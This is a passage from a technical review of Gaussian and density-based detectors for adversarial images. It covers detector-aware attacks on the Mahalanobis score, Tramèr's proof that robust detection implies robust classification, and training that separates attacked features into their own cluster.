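For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance with respect to the features f is 2Σ⁻¹(f − μ). Backpropagation through the network then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. Lee and colleagues' detector already computes this pixel gradient for every image, in a preprocessing step meant to lower the distance, so the defender's own software computes the direction an attacker needs.

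A mixture doesn't change this. The gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the features is

r_1 Σ_1⁻¹(μ_1 − f) + … + r_M Σ_M⁻¹(μ_M − f)

where r_k is component k's share of the density at f, as in the EM algorithm. It points towards the components that fit the features best. A mixture with several peaks also gives the attacker several places to aim for.

A small example shows how much more an attacker must change a picture to evade the score as well as fool the classifier. Suppose the ships' features have mean (4, 0), with variance 2 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and a truck picture has features (0, 0). Raising one pixel by 1 raises both features by 1, and raising a second pixel by 1 raises only the second feature, also by 1. An attacker who only wants the label "ship" might raise the first pixel by 4. The features move to (4, 4), at a squared distance of 16 from the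 ship mean, which is above a detection threshold of 9.21. If the attacker also lowers the second pixel by 4, the features equal the ship mean. The largest change to any pixel is still 4, and the L2 norm of the change rises only from 4 to 5.7.

In real networks, the attacker has a lot of room for such corrections. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values and the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so for small changes there are at least 2,560 independent ways to alter the pixels without moving the features. The attacker is limited by the size of the change needed to bring the features to the right place. Earlier, the low-variance directions looked the most useful for detection, possibly because attacks disturb them as a side effect. If so, an attacker who takes these directions into account can undo the disturbance.

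The same concern applies to the video experiment with coloured borders. A four-pixel border around a 112-by-112 frame lets the attacker choose 5,568 colour values freely, while the densities that detected it best used only 101 logits. The attacker's job is harder because a single border has to work on every video. But the AUROC of 99.4% is for a border made without considering the densities, so it does not show how well they would detect one designed to evade them.

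### Noise that resembles a class

Lee and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows the detector and has full access to a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and to the fitted means and covariances. The attacker generated the noise-like images mentioned earlier by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. One version used the distance at the penultimate layer only, and the other used the distances at the end of every block of layers.

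The results appear only as curves. In both versions, the Gaussian detector separated the generated images from CIFAR-10 test pictures better than softmax confidence, ODIN and LID did, and input preprocessing helped a lot. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to these attacks. They also noted that knowing the means and covariances is a strong assumption, since computing them requires information about the training data.

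The test doesn't settle what happens to a real picture with small changes. A photograph of a truck starts with ordinary features in every layer, and the attacker has to keep most of them ordinary while changing the predicted label. An image that looks like noise has no natural starting point, so making its features look normal in every layer at once may be harder. The attack also minimised only the distance, not the detector's final score, which is computed after preprocessing and a weighted sum over layers.

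The outcome is also odd, because a fully successful minimisation would have put the generated images closer to a class mean than nearly any clean image, and a detector that looks for large distances should have accepted them. In the first version, the detector could have caught the images using the layers that the attacker ignored. In the second, the minimisation may have stopped while the distances were still well above normal. Lee and colleagues don't report the distances it reached, so a weak attack could explain the result as well as a strong detector could.

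### Kernel densities under a detector-aware attack

By then, Carlini and Wagner had already explained that a proper test of a detector puts its score into the attacker's objective. The defences they examined in 2017 included one by Feinman and colleagues, which uses a kernel density as one of its inputs. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), summarising the outcome in *Deep Latent Defence*, write that adversarial examples can evade this defence but need a large distortion. The defence also measures how much predictions vary under dropout, so that measure, not the density, may account for the extra distortion.

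The detector-aware test of the Gaussian-mixture loss described earlier is a better measure of the kernel density on its own. In that test, the density did barely better than guessing on an ordinary network.

### Distorted pictures that keep their label

Borji ran the clearest test of Gaussian scores against an attacker who knows about the detector. The test uses the heavily distorted pictures described earlier, which the network still labels correctly.

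The five volunteers recognised only 85% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 8% of the most distorted ones. The 8% comes from 12 judgements, so the true figure could be as high as 25%. A second network, not used in the attack, still recognised 48.5% of the most distorted pictures, but only 14.5% when random noise of the same size replaced the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack therefore destroys less information about the class than noise of the same size does.

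Scores based on the network's output do not help here. The calibration error was almost zero because the network was confident and correct. The energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, flagged none of the pictures. Unlike softmax, it changes when all the logits rise together, but it counts high logits as a sign of a normal input, and the attack probably raises them. The Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-18, by contrast, flagged all of the pictures, as reported earlier.

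Borji then let the attacker take the Mahalanobis distance into account. The table shows the percentage of distorted pictures that each detector flagged when its threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on held-out clean pictures.

| Detector the attacker accounts for | Tied, penultimate layer | Separate, penultimate layer | Tied, earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Tied, penultimate layer | 0 | 0 | 22 |
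| Tied, both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network kept the correct label on all the pictures in each row, and the distortion stayed as large as before, so evading detection required no trade-off. The attack failed only when it put too much weight on the distance and began to lose the label. Separate covariances didn't help, even though the attacker never targeted them. This makes sense because both detectors use the same class means, and features close enough to a mean look normal under either covariance. Checking a second layer helped a little until the attacker targeted that layer as well.

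Borji's results also weaken Lee and colleagues' point about how much the attacker must know. Attacks made against one detector also evaded a second detector fitted to different images, where detection again fell from 100% to 0%. The attacker therefore needs to know the kind of detector in use and have data similar to the training set, but doesn't need the fitted means and covariances. The same evasion worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

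The detector with a separate covariance for each class lost its apparent robustness once its threshold was set properly. With a threshold calibrated on its own fitting data, it had flagged every distorted picture, however much weight the attacker put on the score, but it had also flagged 77% of clean pictures. The estimation error described earlier can explain most of these false positives, since with 5,000 pictures per class and 512 Gaussian features, a threshold set this way would flag roughly 60% of new clean pictures.

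On a small Vision Transformer, the detector was weak even when the attacker didn't know about it. It flagged 1% of the pictures at the smallest distortion, 14% at the next and 50% at the largest. In the test where the attacker knew about the detector, detection fell from 43% to 0% and the attack succeeded as often as before. The transformer had 1.8 million parameters and an accuracy of 83.2%, so larger pretrained ones might behave differently. The detector did better on a large ImageNet ResNet, where it flagged nearly all distorted pictures when the attacker was unaware of it.

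None of these distorted pictures is misclassified, so they are limited evidence about ordinary adversarial examples. Borji's attacker has an easier task in two ways. The change to the picture can be very large, which leaves more freedom to correct the features, and the features only have to stay near the true class, where the clean picture's features started. An attacker who wants a truck labelled as a ship has to move the features all the way to the ships' cluster with a change too small to notice.

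### Small changes that alter the label

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* runs this harder test on tied covariances. It uses Lee and colleagues' code and their trained ResNet for CIFAR-10, sets the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, and attacks with a version of PGD that also targets the Mahalanobis score. An attack succeeded if the network mislabeled the picture and the detector passed it. The success rate covers only pictures that the network classified correctly and the detector passed before the attack.

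The attack succeeded on 100% of the pictures when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and also when the change was limited to an L2 norm of 1. It succeeded on 76% when the attacker could change only 20 pixel values, by any amount. This fits the idea that an attacker needs many pixels to control many features.

The AUROC for the first two limits was 0%, so the attacked pictures scored as more normal than almost all the clean ones. With hundreds of features, clean pictures rarely lie close to a class mean, so the attack must have moved the attacked pictures' features much closer to a mean than usual. A defender could flag pictures that are unusually close to a mean, but the attacker could then stop at an ordinary distance.

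The baseline was probably weaker than Lee and colleagues' full detector. For LID, the researchers used the raw score without its usual trained classifier, and they seem to have treated the Mahalanobis distance the same way. Even adversarial examples made on a substitute network, without regard for the detector, succeeded 78% of the time. A weak baseline could explain part of the 100% success rate, but an AUROC of 0% means the attacker controlled the score almost completely. Fort's attack on OOD pictures, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

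*Learning to Separate Clusters* also plots the features of attacked pictures. In a network trained to gather each MNIST digit around its own centre, an attack that aimed for the centre of a wrong class produced features that overlapped with that class's clean ones. The same happened in an ordinary classifier and in three other detectors. Where the clusters overlap completely, no density fitted to clean features can separate the two groups, however many components it has. A better-fitting mixture might still narrow the region in which attacked features can go undetected, but neither this study nor Borji's tested mixtures fitted with EM.

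### Robust detection implies robust classification

In 2022, Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason to doubt claims of robust detection. He proved that, if computing time is ignored, detecting attacks of a given size is as hard as correctly classifying inputs under attacks half that size. This holds even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to recover the right label.

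Let A be a classifier combined with a detector, so that it either labels a picture or rejects it. A is robust at distance ε on a clean picture x if it correctly labels x as y and, for every picture within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. We can use A to build a classifier B that never rejects. Given a picture x′, B searches the pictures within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that A accepts, and returns A's label for that picture.

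B is correct for any x′ within ε/2 of x, for three reasons:

1. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and A accepts it.
2. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so the picture is within ε of x.
3. A gives every such picture either the label y or a rejection, so any picture that it accepts has the label y.

A robust detector for changes of up to 8 brightness levels would therefore give us a robust classifier for changes of up to 4.

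We can use this to check how plausible a detector's results are. Borji's ResNet-18 misclassifies 6.5% of clean pictures, and the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flags 5% of them and misses 2% of PGD examples. If the miss rate held for every possible attack of the same size, A would fail on at most 13.5% of pictures, so B would be at least 86.5% accurate against attacks half as large. Borji's adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 45% accurate under PGD. The attack sizes behind these two figures may differ, but it would be very surprising if fitting a few Gaussians to an ordinary network's features worked so much better than adversarial training. More likely, the 2% miss rate doesn't hold for every attack.

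The reduction doesn't produce a practical classifier, because B would take far too long to search every picture within ε/2. Robust detection could therefore still be easier than robust classification when computing time is limited. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the L2 and L∞ norms do. It assumes that A withstands every change up to ε, so it doesn't apply to a detector meant only to catch careless attackers. It also doesn't cover Borji's distorted pictures, which have the correct label and so don't count as failures of A.

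A similar argument in the other direction turns a robust classifier B into an abstaining classifier A with a provable guarantee. Suppose B gives every picture within ε/2 of x the correct label y. Let A accept a picture, and give it B's label, exactly when B gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of that picture. Then A accepts x and labels it y. If A also accepts some x′ within ε of x, the picture halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so x′ must have the same label as x. A therefore never accepts a picture within ε of x with a wrong label.

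This guarantee requires that B handle the clean picture robustly and that someone verify that B's label is constant over a whole region. Methods that certify this exist, but *Learning to Separate Clusters* notes that many take too much computing time for large networks and some lower the network's accuracy. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance, and adding a border to a picture or rotating it slightly can be a very large change in L2 norm.

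### Giving attacked features a cluster of their own

If attacked and clean features overlap, one remedy is to train the network until they don't. This is the main proposal of *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*. Each class gets a Gaussian with a fixed mean and the identity matrix as its covariance, and one further centre, at the origin, is reserved for attacked pictures. Training alternates between two phases:

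1. Attack the current network, with the aim of both changing the label and passing the detector.
2. Assign the successful attacks to the extra centre and the failed ones to their original class, then train the network to move all features towards their assigned centres.

In use, the distance to the nearest class mean decides both the label and whether to reject the picture. The table shows the success rate (%) of detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate. The third column is for a version without the extra centre, which assigns all attacked pictures to their original class. The last column is for softmax confidence in a network with standard adversarial training.

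| Limit on the change | With extra centre | Without extra centre | Softmax, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel value | 40 | 55 | 44 |
| 0.06 per pixel value | 61 | 89 | 80 |
| L2 norm of 1 | 48 | 60 | 67 |
| Sum of all changes at most 50 | 72 | 94 | 98 |
| 20 pixel values | 53 | 60 | 53 |

The extra centre lowered the success rate in every row, and these rates are far below the 100% for Lee and colleagues' score. Training used attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, and the gains were largest against attacks unlike these. At that size, softmax confidence after adversarial training did nearly as well. It also ranked pictures better, with an AUROC of 89% compared with 69% for the Gaussian distance. Much of the robustness therefore comes from training on attacked pictures, and the Gaussians may add little at the attack size used in training. The network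 is also less accurate on clean pictures, at 84% compared with 93% for the network in the Mahalanobis test.

Success rates like these are lower bounds, because a better attack could succeed more often. The researchers checked for a common problem, in which a network resists attack only because its gradients are uninformative. The attack succeeded almost every time when they allowed very large changes, and attacks that don't use gradients did no better than those that do. Both results suggest the gradients were informative.

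On MNIST, the success rate depended heavily on the attack. With the L2 norm limited to 2 and a false-positive rate of 2%, detector-aware PGD succeeded on 5% of the digits and a detector-aware CW attack on 57%. The CW attack succeeded on only 7% against a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The paper reports a worst case of 51% for its method on MNIST, but that comparison included only PGD, and the 57% from its later CW test is higher. On CIFAR-10, a variant of PGD with momentum raised the success rate from 58% to 68% for changes of up to 0.06, at a 5% false-positive rate.

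### Detection on top of adversarial training

Zizzo and colleagues combine adversarial training with a detector that uses nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians. Small networks called encoders compress the outputs of the first few layers into 10 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. They are trained to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart. For a new picture, the detector finds the ten nearest training pictures in each compressed space and counts how many belong to a class other than the predicted one. It flags the picture as suspicious if there are too many.

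Counting neighbours has no useful gradient, so the detector-aware attack used a substitute. It first changed the label and then moved the compressed features towards the centre of the wrong class. This table shows the results, in percent, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN:

| Data and attack | Correctly classified | Correctly classified or detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
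| MNIST, detector-unaware PGD | 91.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, detector-aware | 92.7 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
| SVHN, detector-unaware PGD | 22.6 | 79.7 | 90.6 |
| SVHN, detector-aware | 28.9 | 51.3 | 81.1 |

The second column of figures reflects both the classifier and the detector. On SVHN, the detector caught 74% of the misclassified images when the attacker ignored it and 32% when the attacker took it into account. On MNIST, the rate fell from 72% to 40%, though adversarial training had left few mistakes to catch. Even the lower rates exceeded the false-positive rates of 10% on SVHN and 2% on MNIST, so the detector still provided some information against an attacker who knew about it.

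On SVHN, the detector-aware attack left 28.9% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 22.6% for plain PGD, so some attacks that could change the label could not also evade the detector. Borji found no such trade-off in a test on distorted pictures, even with an adversarially trained network. The large changes allowed in that test probably explain much of the difference.

The SVHN result may still overstate how well the defence works. The centre of a class is only a rough guide to where its training pictures lie, so an attacker with a closer substitute for the neighbour count could do better. The detector-aware attack also limited the change to each pixel value, and adversarial training had prepared the network for that kind of change. Under a detector-unaware CW attack, which limits the L2 norm instead, the classifier got only 3.2% of SVHN pictures right. The detector caught nearly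 all the misclassified pictures, but against a detector-aware attack that limits the L2 norm, the defence would depend almost entirely on the detector.
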